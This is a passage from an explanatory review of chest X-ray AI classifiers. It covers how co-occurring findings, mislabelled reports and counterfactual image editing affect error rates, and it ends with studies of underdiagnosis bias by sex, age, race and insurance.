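A network trained on these images can use edema as a shortcut for cardiomegaly. It will then produce false alarms in patients with edema and a normal heart, and miss cardiomegaly in patients with an enlarged heart and clear lungs.

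Gogineni and colleagues treat the correlations as useful evidence, since radiologists also interpret an ambiguous shadow differently when the heart is enlarged. They built a network that passes information between findings and used the table to set the starting strength of each connection. Its average AUROC on CheXpert's validation images was 0.895, versus 0.889 without the connections. The gain is small, and the validation images came from the same hospital as the training images, so they probably contain the same combinations of findings. A harder test would use patients whose findings do not follow the usual pattern.

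### Ten leading models on the same 700 studies

In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked for characteristics that predict a classifier's errors. They chose ten models from the top of the CheXpert competition's leaderboard, with no two sharing a name or submitter. Each model scored the five findings in the table above on a test set of 700 examinations, containing 902 images. Board-certified radiologists had labelled the test set, so the results do not depend on labelling software.

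For each finding, Chen and colleagues set the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on 504 of the studies. They marked every prediction as right or wrong, then used logistic regression to relate the errors to the patients' characteristics:

log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *q* is the probability of an error and each *x* is a characteristic, such as age or the presence of edema. The odds ratio, *e*^*β*, is the factor that multiplies the odds of an error when *x* rises by one and the other characteristics stay the same.

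The first 50 regressions, one for each model and finding, predicted errors from age, sex, the presence of a lateral (side-on) view and the numbers of AP and PA views. Age was a significant predictor (p < 0.05) in 24 of the 50, including seven of the ten for cardiomegaly. Its average odds ratio ranged from 1.008 to 1.018 across findings. If the unit was one year, 1.018 means a patient 30 years older has about 1.7 times the odds of an error. A lateral view greatly reduced the odds of an edema error in two models, with odds ratios of about 0.06. Sex did not predict errors in any regression.

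Chen and colleagues then replaced these characteristics with the other findings on the image. They left out labels that overlap by definition with the target finding, such as pneumonia when the task was to detect consolidation.

| Co-occurring finding | Errors it predicted (number of models out of ten) |
|---|---|
| Support devices | Pleural effusion (4), cardiomegaly (3), consolidation (2) |
| Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion (5), cardiomegaly (1), edema (1) |
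| Cardiomegaly | Edema (3), pleural effusion (2), consolidation (1) |
| Consolidation | Edema (2), cardiomegaly (1), pleural effusion (1) |
| Lung lesion | Consolidation (3), atelectasis (1) |
| Edema | Cardiomegaly (2) |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a wide central shadow) | Edema (1), pleural effusion (1) |

In the two models where edema predicted cardiomegaly errors, the odds ratios were 2.8 and 2.2. At those odds ratios, a 15% error rate in patients without edema would correspond to 33% or 28% in otherwise similar patients with edema. The models may have learned that the two findings go together, but edema can also blur the edge of the heart and make its size harder to judge. The link between pneumothorax and effusion errors could come from chest drains, which doctors use to treat both conditions. Chen and colleagues could not investigate causes because they had only the models' scores.

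Many of these links could be chance. Ten models, five tasks and about a dozen other findings per task make roughly 600 tests, of which about 30 would reach p < 0.05 even if no finding had any effect. The table contains 34 such results. A link between the same pair of findings in five of the ten models seems less likely to be chance, but all ten were tested on the same patients. If a few patients with a pneumothorax happened to have effusions that were hard to see, several models would have missed them.

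Chen and colleagues also averaged the odds ratios across the ten models. None of the averages was clearly different from 1, so they could not say whether any characteristic generally raises or lowers the error rate. However, the intervals are strangely wide, and the averaging may have exaggerated the uncertainty. For age and cardiomegaly the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.94, but an odds ratio near 1.02 can only be significant in a single model if that model's interval is narrow.

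Atelectasis and consolidation look alike and often occur together, yet neither predicted errors on the other in any model. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict a model's errors on a finding from the clinical features and the model's score for that finding. Its average AUROC was 0.881, and adding the model's scores for the other four findings did not improve it (0.880).

Older people tend to have more diseases, which might explain why age predicted errors. To check, Chen and colleagues put age and the number of comorbidities into one regression. The number of comorbidities was not significant for any model or finding, so they rejected the explanation.

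That conclusion is too strong. A simple count gives every disease the same weight, although some may make errors more likely and others less. The regressions also counted misses and false alarms together. If additional disease on an image causes more false alarms and fewer misses, the total may hardly change. Larger studies that measured misses and false alarms separately suggest that this happens.

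### False alarms from commercial tools

In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four commercial products on 2,040 consecutive adults X-rayed at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The median age was 72. Two thoracic radiologists labelled each X-ray with access to all of the patient's earlier and later scans, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The products looked for pneumothorax, pleural effusion and airspace disease, an opacity that pneumonia or edema can cause.

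Plesner and colleagues then compared specificity in patients without the target finding by the number of findings on their X-rays. The ranges cover the different products.

| Target finding | Specificity with no finding or one | Specificity with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pleural effusion | 95–100% | 65–92% |
| Pneumothorax | 99–100% | 96–99% |

In the worst case, a product reported airspace disease in 73% of the 421 patients who had at least four other findings but no airspace disease. Small numbers cannot explain a result in a group that size, and prevalence cannot explain it either, because nobody in the comparison had airspace disease.

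The drop was largest for airspace disease, which resembles many other opacities, and smallest for pneumothorax, which appears dark rather than white. This is consistent with the products confusing findings that look alike. In one patient, all four products mistook lung scarring (fibrosis) for airspace disease. But the same pattern could also occur if the products had learned which findings go together, since airspace disease often accompanies effusions and enlarged hearts.

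The X-ray view is another possible cause. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, includes charts showing that specificity was generally lower on AP views. Patients with many findings are more likely to be too ill to stand, which makes an AP view more likely, so some of the drop may come from the view. Comparing patients by number of findings and by view separately cannot distinguish the two effects. An experiment that adds one finding to an otherwise unchanged X-ray avoids this problem.

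Whatever the cause, a drop of this size can produce a gap in false positive rates between groups of patients. Suppose a product's specificity for airspace disease is 90% in patients with few findings and 50% in patients with many. The false positive rate is then 14% in a group where 10% of the unaffected patients have many findings, and 22% in a group where 30% do.

Plesner and colleagues tested products that were on sale by 2023, and current versions may do better. A later test of a different product gives mixed evidence. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran hChestXR, made by the Istanbul company HeviAI, on X-rays of 940 adults from three Turkish hospitals and one in Bulgaria. Every patient also had a CT scan, which shows the chest in slices and reveals much that an X-ray misses. Radiologists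 used the CT to confirm each abnormality, then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray.

| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 64% | 91% | 56% |
| Pulmonary edema | 74% | 95% | 43% |
| Consolidation or opacity | 77% | 82% | 49% |
| Nodule or mass | 77% | 89% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 84% | 87% | 63% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 98% | 48% |
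| Fracture | 91% | 98% | 58% |

About half of the consolidation alarms were correct, as were 40 to 50% of the airspace disease alarms in the Danish study, according to RSNA. Prevalence was similar in the two studies (18% for consolidation or opacity, 19% for airspace disease). The 2026 product shows no obvious advance on this kind of finding, but the comparison is rough because the definitions differ and Basar and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if the software marked the right place on the image.

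Their study cannshow whether co-occurring findings caused the false alarms, because it pools results from patients with one abnormality and patients with several. The 441 patients with a visible abnormality had 698 abnormalities in total, so many must have had more than one. Specificity for consolidation ranged from 73% to 92% across hospitals, and Basar and colleagues list patient mix as one of several possible reasons.

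The design also excludes most errors caused by one finding hiding another. If fluid or consolidation covered an abnormality, the radiologists classed it as not visible on the X-ray, so missing it did not lower the measured sensitivity. The sensitivities in the table may therefore be too high for patients with extensive disease. The software can also miss a second abnormality that isn't hidden. In a woman under surveillance for bladder cancer, it marked a consolidation in the right lung but missed a visible nodule in the left.

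### Missed disease when there is only one finding

If classifiers give higher scores to images with more disease, they should also miss an abnormality more often when it is the patient's only one. Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *The Subgroup Imperative*, ran an external test large enough to look for this, applying four classifiers to PA X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking bias*, summarised the results for one of the four, which was trained on CheXpert.

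The model's "no finding" output separated normal from abnormal X-rays with 76% accuracy over 197,540 images. Sensitivity was lower for every type of abnormality when it was the only one on the image. Sensitivity was also low, and specificity high, in patients under 40 and in emergency patients. In patients over 65 and those in intensive care, the model missed few abnormalities but raised many false alarms.

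This happens when scores are higher in one group and the same threshold is used for everyone. Age is also difficult to separate from disease. Patients over 65 and intensive care patients probably have more findings per image than young emergency patients, so the age gap may partly reflect the number of findings. The number of findings could also partly explain the 23-point differences in sensitivity and specificity between two types of X-ray machine, because hospitals often keep different machines in different departments.

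Classifiers would miss solitary findings more often than multiple findings on this task even if they had learned no correlations between findings. An X-ray with several findings gives a model several chances to call it abnormal. If a model detects each finding 60% of the time, independently of the others, it flags 60% of X-rays with one finding and 94% of those with three (1 − 0.4³). Solitary findings may also be milder. The higher miss rate matters for emergency patients, whose only sign of disease may be one small abnormality, but it is weak evidence that the model uses one finding to detect another.

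Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) describe a smaller test at the same hospitals in *The Challenge Dataset*. They assembled 410 X-rays, some chosen to be difficult, and used them to test a commercial model and three models trained on public data. Overall, sensitivity was 21 points below the developers' figures. For images with a solitary finding, the gap was 46 points, but there were only 20 such images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 to 69 points.

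Heming and colleagues reported similar performance across sexes and ancestries. The ancestry result is weak evidence about race, because the researchers inferred ancestry from patients' names and put African and Indian names in one category.

### Findings the report leaves out

Some apparent model errors may be mistakes in the labels. Sanayei and colleagues note that radiologists often omit findings they consider irrelevant from their reports. For example, a radiologist describing a large pneumothorax may not mention a small area of atelectasis beside it. Chen and colleagues suggest that readers may also sometimes stop searching after they find one abnormality. In both cases, the labelling software records the second finding as absent, so a model's correct detection counts as a false positive.

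Omissions like these could make a model's measured false positive rate differ between groups even when the model is equally accurate in both. Suppose a model detects 80% of real atelectasis cases and has a true false positive rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 patients whose reports do not mention atelectasis do have it, the model flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. All 170 count as false positives, so the measured rate is 17%. In a healthier group where only 20 of the 1,000 have it, the measured rate is 11.4%.

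*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured how often labels taken from reports differ from labels taken from images, using 650 examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled each X-ray without the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports separately, without seeing the images.

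Of 165 X-rays that the image readers labelled positive for atelectasis, 123 (75%) had a report that was not positive for it. Consolidation showed the opposite mismatch, with 93 of 148 positive reports (63%) belonging to X-rays that the image readers had not labelled positive. The reporting radiologist may know about a fever or cough that makes consolidation likely, while a reader with only the image often writes "opacity", a less specific term.

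The two image readers hardly agreed on atelectasis, so the atelectasis figure does not mean that reports missed three quarters of real cases. Their kappa was 0.15, compared with 0.67 for pleural effusion, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final image labels also closely matched a rule that counts a finding as present if either reader saw it, which makes the number of positives high. Many of the 123 may be faint shadows that one radiologist would call atelectasis and another would ignore.

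Even different parts of one report can disagree. Fytas and colleagues labelled the detailed description and the summary separately in the reports of 735 MIMIC-CXR examinations. For atelectasis, the kappa between the two was 0.20. CheXpert's labels come from the summary, where a radiologist has most reason to leave out a minor finding.

The choice of labels also affects which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a wide range of models on the Cambridge images against both the reports and the image labels. The best model for atelectasis against the reports ranked ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the best model against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the reports. Rankings for pleural effusion barely changed.

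These problems affect some results on co-occurring findings more than others. Ahluwalia and colleagues used software to extract their labels from reports. In a description of their data, *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)*, they report that the software was 94% accurate on 502 reports. That figure measures how well the software read the reports, so it does not count findings that the radiologist left out. They also list known errors in how the software handled wording about the heart, which may partly explain the low sensitivity for cardiomegaly.

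Omitted findings cannot explain the drop in specificity in the Danish hospitals, because Plesner and colleagues had radiologists relabel every image with the patient's other scans available. Chen and colleagues also used radiologists' labels, but the low agreement in Cambridge suggests that another radiologist would have agreed with the model on some of the atelectasis "errors" in their regressions.

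## Adding a finding to a normal X-ray to see which predictions change

Comparing different patients cannot show that a model uses one finding to predict another. A model may give higher edema scores to patients with an enlarged heart because it uses the enlarged heart as a sign of edema, or because these patients have edema more often. Comparing only patients without edema, as Plesner and colleagues did for airspace disease, rules out the second explanation, but those with and without an enlarged heart may still differ in age or X-ray view.

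Editing the image avoids this problem. Software can enlarge the heart on a normal X-ray while the patient, machine and view stay the same. Any rise in the edema score can then be attributed to the larger heart, but only if the edit changed nothing else. Researchers call the edited image a counterfactual because it shows how the same X-ray would have looked with one thing different.

### How RoentMod edits an X-ray

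Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used this approach to test four existing models. Their editor relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. In training, the network receives images with random noise added, along with a text description, and learns to predict the noise. It can then start from pure noise, remove a little at a time and arrive at a new image that fits a description. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray instead:

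1. Add noise to a normal X-ray, enough to hide fine detail but not the overall anatomy. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (maximum change), Cooke and colleagues chose 0.4 after a radiologist had reviewed trial images.
2. Give the diffusion model a short prompt, such as "cardiomegaly" or "right pleural effusion".
3. Remove the noise in small steps, steering each step towards the prompt.

The edited X-ray should show the same chest with one new finding. To make the edits, Cooke and colleagues used the diffusion model from RoentGen without training it further. That model is a general-purpose image generator that other researchers had already fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR.

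A radiologist and a radiology resident then checked 800 edited images, 400 each, made by editing 100 normal MIMIC-CXR X-rays eight times each. Without knowing the prompts, they judged 745 of the edited images (93%) realistic. They found the requested abnormality in 89% of images for pneumonia, 92% for cardiomegaly, 93% for pleural effusion, 97% for edema, and 99% for both lung mass and hernia (abdominal organs pushing up into the chest). They found emphysema and lung nodules in only 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped those two findings. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so these percentages may be too high.

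### Shifts in four models

Cooke and colleagues ran each model on normal X-rays and on versions edited to add one of the six remaining findings. A score of 0.3 can be high for one model and ordinary for another, so they converted each score to its percentile among that model's scores on the whole dataset. They then took the median change in percentile for each pair of added and predicted findings.

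| Model | Training images | Shift in scores for findings that were not requested |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision (NIH) | NIH | Smaller than in the version trained on four datasets |
| TorchXRayVision (all) | NIH, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, PadChest | Large for every finding after adding a mass, effusion, cardiomegaly or edema |
| ELIXR-B, a Google foundation model | MIMIC-CXR and private collections from India and Illinois | Large for every finding, and 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and edema |
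| Ark+, a foundation model | Six public datasets | Smallest overall, but an added mass raised every other finding by 20 to 58 points |

Cooke and colleagues concluded that all four models probably use other findings as shortcuts, giving sicker patients higher scores for everything. The percentiles make it hard to tell how many false alarms this would cause. Hernia appears on only 0.3% of the NIH images they used, so most hernia scores are presumably close to zero. A tiny increase in score could move an image from the 20th percentile to the 70th and still leave the score far below any sensible threshold.

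### How much of the shift was correct

RoentMod often added findings that the prompt had not requested. The readers found cardiomegaly in 92% of images edited to show edema, and in 35–50% of images edited to show each of the other findings. They found edema in 46% of images edited to show cardiomegaly. RoentGen had learned what edema looks like from Boston patients, many of whom also had enlarged hearts, so RoentMod had the same kind of correlation that it was supposed to detect in other models.

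Some of the shifts were therefore correct. A model that raises its cardiomegaly score after RoentMod adds edema is usually right, because the heart on the edited image is larger. Other shifts are harder to justify. If at most half of the images with an added mass also have an enlarged heart, an accurate model should raise its cardiomegaly score only in those images, and the median should change little. Real edema also can't explain the whole rise in ELIXR-B's edema scores, because the readers found edema in less than half of the images even when the prompt was cardiomegaly.

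The editing process could also have caused some of the shift. Both foundation models tended to report edema whatever finding RoentMod had added, as would be expected if the generator left a faint haze on every image. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited images may contain changes too subtle for a reader to see. Their main test compared edited images with untouched originals, so it cannot separate the effect of the added finding from the effect of the editing itself. A useful control would be to edit each X-ray with a prompt for a normal chest and measure how much the scores change.

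In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut themselves, which gave them a baseline for comparison. They trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, each with a different strength of artificial correlation between effusion and the X-ray view, then edited the view in the test images. Changing the view changed the effusion prediction in 11% of images for the classifier trained with no artificial correlation, and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest. All ten had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so ordinary testing would have given little warning. Editing can therefore detect a known shortcut, but some predictions change even when no shortcut has been planted.

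Results on edited images can also be checked against results on real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from one scanner manufacturer or one sex. They used edited images to predict how performance would change on the other manufacturer or sex, then measured the change on real images. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93 for scanners and 0.85 for sex. With simple alterations such as extra contrast or blur, it was at most 0.30 for scanners and about 0.47 for sex. Each correlation was calculated from only 18 classifiers, which shared designs and test images, and none of the edits added a disease, so this is only indirect support for RoentMod.

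Newer editors add fewer unrequested changes. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, trained an editor on pairs of X-rays from the same patient in which the requested finding had changed and the reports mentioned no other new finding. The editor also learns which region to change and copies the original pixels everywhere else. Across 2,400 requests, it made an unrequested change in 0.8% of images, compared with 7–9% for three earlier editors, which did not include RoentMod. Two readers who did not know which editor had produced each image put the rate at 1.7% in a sample of 240. All the images came from MIMIC-CXR. Repeating the four-model test with an editor like this would show how much of the original result came from unrequested findings.

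If adding a mass to a normal X-ray raises the pneumonia score, the model may have learned that the two findings tend to occur together, or it may confuse them because they look alike. Even a perfect edit would not distinguish these explanations. Better examples of masses would help with confusion but might do nothing about a learned correlation. Confusion is a less likely explanation when adding edema changes the hernia score, because edema appears as a diffuse haze and looks little like a hernia.

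### Training on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also used RoentMod to train a new model. They generated 10,000 normal X-rays with RoentGen and edited each one repeatedly, then trained a network on most of these images together with real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients. For findings the prompt had not requested, they used the rates from the reader study as labels. An image edited to show cardiomegaly, for example, had an edema label of 0.46, so the loss was lowest when the network gave it an edema score of 0.46. These labels account for unrequested findings on average but don't identify which images contain them.

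The new model's scores for findings the edit wasn't meant to add changed much less on edited images. The table compares its AUROC on real images with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained only on NIH images.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
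| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | – |
| Mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The gains were 3 to 19 points on NIH images. On PadChest and CheXpert images, which neither model was trained on, the gains were mostly 1 to 7 points, with a gain of 11 points for hernia. MIMIC-CXR is not a fully external test because RoentGen was trained on its images.

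Removing shortcuts probably did not produce all of these gains. The NIH images that Cooke and colleagues used include only 268 with edema and 191 with a hernia, and RoentMod supplied thousands more of each. Performance on NIH images improved most for those two findings, as would be expected if the old model had seen too few examples. The two networks also had the same basic design, but different teams trained them using different procedures. A fairer comparison would train one network twice, with and without the edited images, and keep the number of examples of each finding equal.

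More real data may be at least as effective. Ark+ was not trained on PadChest, yet it outperformed the new model there on five of the six findings, including pneumonia (0.88 against 0.69) and edema (0.88 against 0.81).

Training on the edited images also introduced a new error. Each edit was meant to add only one finding, so the network learned to treat one abnormality as evidence against others, and its scores are now too low when a second finding is present. This makes it more likely to miss one of the findings in a patient with both pneumonia and an effusion. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to one image or recalibrating the scores. The new model also still overestimated pneumonia when a mass was added and cardiomegaly when edema was added.

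### When one finding is good evidence for another

Some researchers think models should use co-occurring findings, as Gogineni and colleagues did with CheXpert's correlations. A pleural effusion, for example, can collapse the lung by pressing on it, so a shadow beside an effusion is more likely to be atelectasis than the same shadow in an otherwise normal chest.

Chest CT results fit both views. In *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models*, Tushar, D'Anniballe and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 5,044 scans to detect atelectasis, effusion, emphysema and lung nodules. The networks detected atelectasis better when the patient also had an effusion. For nodules, the AUROC was above 0.80 when the patient also had emphysema and below 0.65 when nodules were the only disease.

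Tushar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network trained on all the diseases together benefited from clinically meaningful combinations of them. They also warn that a network trained only to separate nodules from normal scans may have detected larger, easier diseases instead. The warning is well founded, because the normal scans in that task showed no disease. A network that could detect emphysema but not nodules would still rank patients with both above the normal ones. Comparing emphysema patients with and without nodules would show whether the network could detect the nodules.

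Srivastava, Gupta and Nath (2025), in *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, let a network learn which findings should influence each other. The network first computes a raw number *z* for each finding and converts it to a score *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). It then adjusts every raw number using the scores for the other findings:

*z′* = *z* + 0.3 *pA*

*z* and *p* are lists with one entry per finding, and *A* is a table of learned weights. All the weights start at zero, and the loss includes a penalty on their size, so only useful weights should grow. Suppose the weight from cardiomegaly to edema is 2, the cardiomegaly score is 0.9 and the lungs give no evidence either way about edema (*z* = 0, a score of 0.50). The adjustment adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.54, which raises the edema score to 0.63.

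The average AUROC was 0.926 on held-out images from the same benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues report a nearly identical figure for the network without this step and describe the benefit as small but consistent. They did not test the model at another hospital, where a learned correlation is most likely to cause errors.

Whether using the correlation helps depends on whether it still holds where the model is used. Probability theory gives the right adjustment:

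odds of edema after seeing the lungs = odds before × likelihood ratio

In CheXpert's training images, which came from Stanford, 49% of those with cardiomegaly also had edema. If the lungs' appearance is twice as likely with edema as without it (a likelihood ratio of 2), the probability of edema rises to 66%. In the NIH images used by Cooke and colleagues, 1,520 showed cardiomegaly and only 268 showed edema, so at most 18% of the cardiomegaly images could have had both. The same lung appearance in those images would give a probability of at most 31%. A network that had learned the Stanford correlation would overestimate edema in the NIH patients with cardiomegaly, while one that ignored the heart would lose useful information at Stanford.

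Some of the difference arises because the NIH count covers only PA views, which exclude most bedridden patients, and the CheXpert count treats uncertain labels as positive. But a clinic whose patients can all stand would face much the same mismatch. The mismatch can also arise within one hospital. If edema accompanies cardiomegaly more often in older patients than in younger ones, a model that applies the average to everyone will produce extra false positives in younger patients and miss cases in older ones.

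A correlation with a physical cause, such as fluid collapsing the lung, is more likely to hold at other hospitals than one that depends on which patients a hospital admits. Training on data from several hospitals does not reliably remove correlations that depend on admissions, because, as Zech and colleagues found, networks can identify the hospital an image came from. *When More is Less* (2023) examined chest X-rays from four hospitals and found that adding a hospital's data to the training set could lower accuracy in the worst-served group. Balancing prevalence often helped, but it did not always undo the harm caused by an added hospital.

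### Separating a disease from sex, age and other disease

A more general approach is to train a network to separate evidence of the disease from evidence about the patient. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) divides the numbers a network computes from each image into one part for the disease and one for each named confounder. A second network estimates the mutual information between the disease part and the rest, which measures how much information one gives about the other and is zero when they are independent. The loss includes this estimate as a penalty, so training pushes the parts towards independence.

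They tested MIMM-X on pleural effusion in CheXpert. In one experiment, they chose training images so that effusion went with a particular sex and age group 90% of the time. In another, they correlated effusion only with sex and left age and co-occurring lung disease as they were in the data. They compared MIMM-X with an ordinary network and with rebalancing, which repeats images of under-represented combinations during training. The table gives accuracy on new images with the training correlation, with the correlation reversed and with no correlation.

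| Planted correlation | Method | Same as training | Reversed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Ordinary network | 83% | 43% | 64% |
| Sex and age | Rebalancing | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| Sex and age | MIMM-X | 86% | 70% | 77% |
| Sex only | Ordinary network | 85% | 57% | 72% |
| Sex only | Rebalancing | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| Sex only | MIMM-X | 82% | 70% | 73% |

MIMM-X prevented most of the collapse when the correlation reversed, but so did rebalancing, a much simpler method. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing needs more training examples, and both methods require someone to name the confounders in advance.

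The results provide little evidence about co-occurring disease. MIMM-X reduced all 12 other conditions to a single yes-or-no label, and even the part of the network assigned to that label predicted it with only about 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If the network could barely detect other disease, keeping it separate from effusion was an easy test. Complete separation may also be undesirable, because an effusion and the lung it has collapsed overlap on the image, and forcing the evidence for them to be independent could discard real signs of both.

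Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several separation methods on the same finding, effusion, with sex as the only confounder. They paired effusion with one sex in 95% of the training images. When the test images reversed this pairing, an ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.46. Rebalancing raised it to 0.84 and the best separation methods to 0.85, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The gains depended on the strength of the training correlation, so they would probably be smaller with the weaker correlations in most hospital data.

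The methods differed more in how much information about sex remained in the network. Müller and Berens tried to identify the patient's sex from the numbers the network used to detect effusion. They succeeded 85% of the time with the ordinary network, 67% after rebalancing and 52–54% with the two best separation methods. Yet when the correlation was reversed, the rebalanced network detected effusion about as well as the networks trained with those two methods, so information about sex can remain in a network without measurably harming the diagnosis.

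## Missed disease by race, sex and insurance: the 2021 underdiagnosis study and its critics

Müller and Berens set the correlation between effusion and sex themselves, but nobody controls it in ordinary hospital data. Most researchers who study race, sex and insurance train a classifier in the usual way, then compare its error rates between groups. The best-known example is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It found that models were more likely to classify a sick patient as healthy if the patient was young, female, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Critics replied that the data could not show whether the models, the labels or the mix of patients caused these gaps.

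### Sensitivity gaps in three datasets

A year earlier, in *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined individual findings. They trained a 121-layer convolutional network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images, and all three combined, using only the eight labels the datasets share. For each label, they compared sensitivity between groups. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups, averaged over labels, and the groups that most often fell below the others.

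| Characteristic | Dataset | Average gap (points) | Most often worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | MIMIC-CXR | 7.2 | Women (10 of 13 findings) |
| Sex | CheXpert | 6.2 | Women (7 of 13) |
| Sex | NIH | 19.0 | Women (8 of 14) |
| Sex | Combined | 4.5 | Women (4 of 7) |
| Age | MIMIC-CXR | 24.5 | Under 20 and 20–40 (7 of 13 each) |
| Age | CheXpert | 27.0 | Under 20, 20–40 and over 80 (7 of 13 each) |
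| Age | NIH | 41.3 | 60–80 (7 of 14) |
| Age | Combined | 21.5 | Under 20 (5 of 7) |
| Race | MIMIC-CXR | 22.6 | Hispanic patients (9 of 13) |
| Insurance | MIMIC-CXR | 10.0 | Medicaid patients (10 of 13) |

Some of these gaps are partly noise. Chance alone will produce a larger gap between the best and worst of six racial groups than between two sexes, and only about 80 of the MIMIC-CXR test images came from American Indian and Alaska Native patients. For emphysema in the NIH data, the age gap was 100 points, which means the model found every case in one age group and none in another. That is hardly possible unless the groups had very few cases. A count of 7 findings out of 13 is also close to the half expected by chance. The results for women and Medicaid patients in MIMIC-CXR are harder to attribute to chance.

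Combining the datasets gave the smallest gaps for sex and age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggested that mixing sources reduces the bias of any one hospital's data collection. But the combined set also had more test images and fewer labels, and both could shrink the gaps.

They then tested whether a group gets worse results on diseases for which it supplies few of the cases. For each group, they correlated the gap on each finding with the group's share of the patients who had it. Only 6 of 33 correlations were significant after correction for the number of tests. Women made up 45% of the NIH cases each of consolidation, nodules and pneumothorax, yet the model's sensitivity for women was 15.5 points lower than for men on consolidation, 7.9 points lower on nodules and 4.7 points higher on pneumothorax. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that adding more patients from a group might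 not close its gaps.

The NIH example supports that conclusion better than the correlations do. Each correlation used at most about 14 labels, so it had to exceed roughly 0.76 to be significant, and most of the 33 were positive. A group's share of the cases also differs from prevalence within the group, since white patients can supply most of the cases of a disease that few white patients have. The test therefore leaves open whether differences in prevalence cause the gaps, and the critics of the 2021 study took up that possibility.

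### The 2021 study

Sensitivity for single findings treats every miss alike, but some misses matter more. Suppose a hospital uses software for triage, to decide which patients a doctor sees first. If the software reports the wrong disease, the patient still reaches a doctor, who can correct the mistake. If it reports no disease, the patient goes to the back of the queue. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore studied the "no finding" label, which is positive when an X-ray has none of the disease labels. Their underdiagnosis rate for a group is

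P(model predicts "no finding" | patient belongs to the group and the label records a disease)

The opposite error is overdiagnosis, in which the model reports disease in a patient labelled "no finding".

The researchers used the same datasets and network design as in *CheXclusion* and trained each model five times from different random starting points. The network received only the images, not the patient's race, sex, age or insurance. They applied the same threshold to all patients, choosing the one with the highest F1 score, 2*SP*/(*S* + *P*), where *S* is sensitivity and *P* is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

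Only MIMIC-CXR included data on patients' race and insurance, and about 100,000 of its images lacked this data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues excluded patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, because age would confound the comparison.

| Dataset | Sex with more underdiagnosis | Age with most underdiagnosis | Other groups with high rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | Under 20 | Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients |
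| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 | Not recorded |
| NIH | Men | Over 80 | Not recorded |
| Combined | Women | Under 20 | Not recorded |

In *Supplementary Materials for Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues report a slight sex gap in CheXpert. The NIH results are in the opposite direction. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is researching, and people over 80 account for just 1% of its images, so its age result is unreliable. The sex result is harder to dismiss because there are tens of thousands of images each from men and women.

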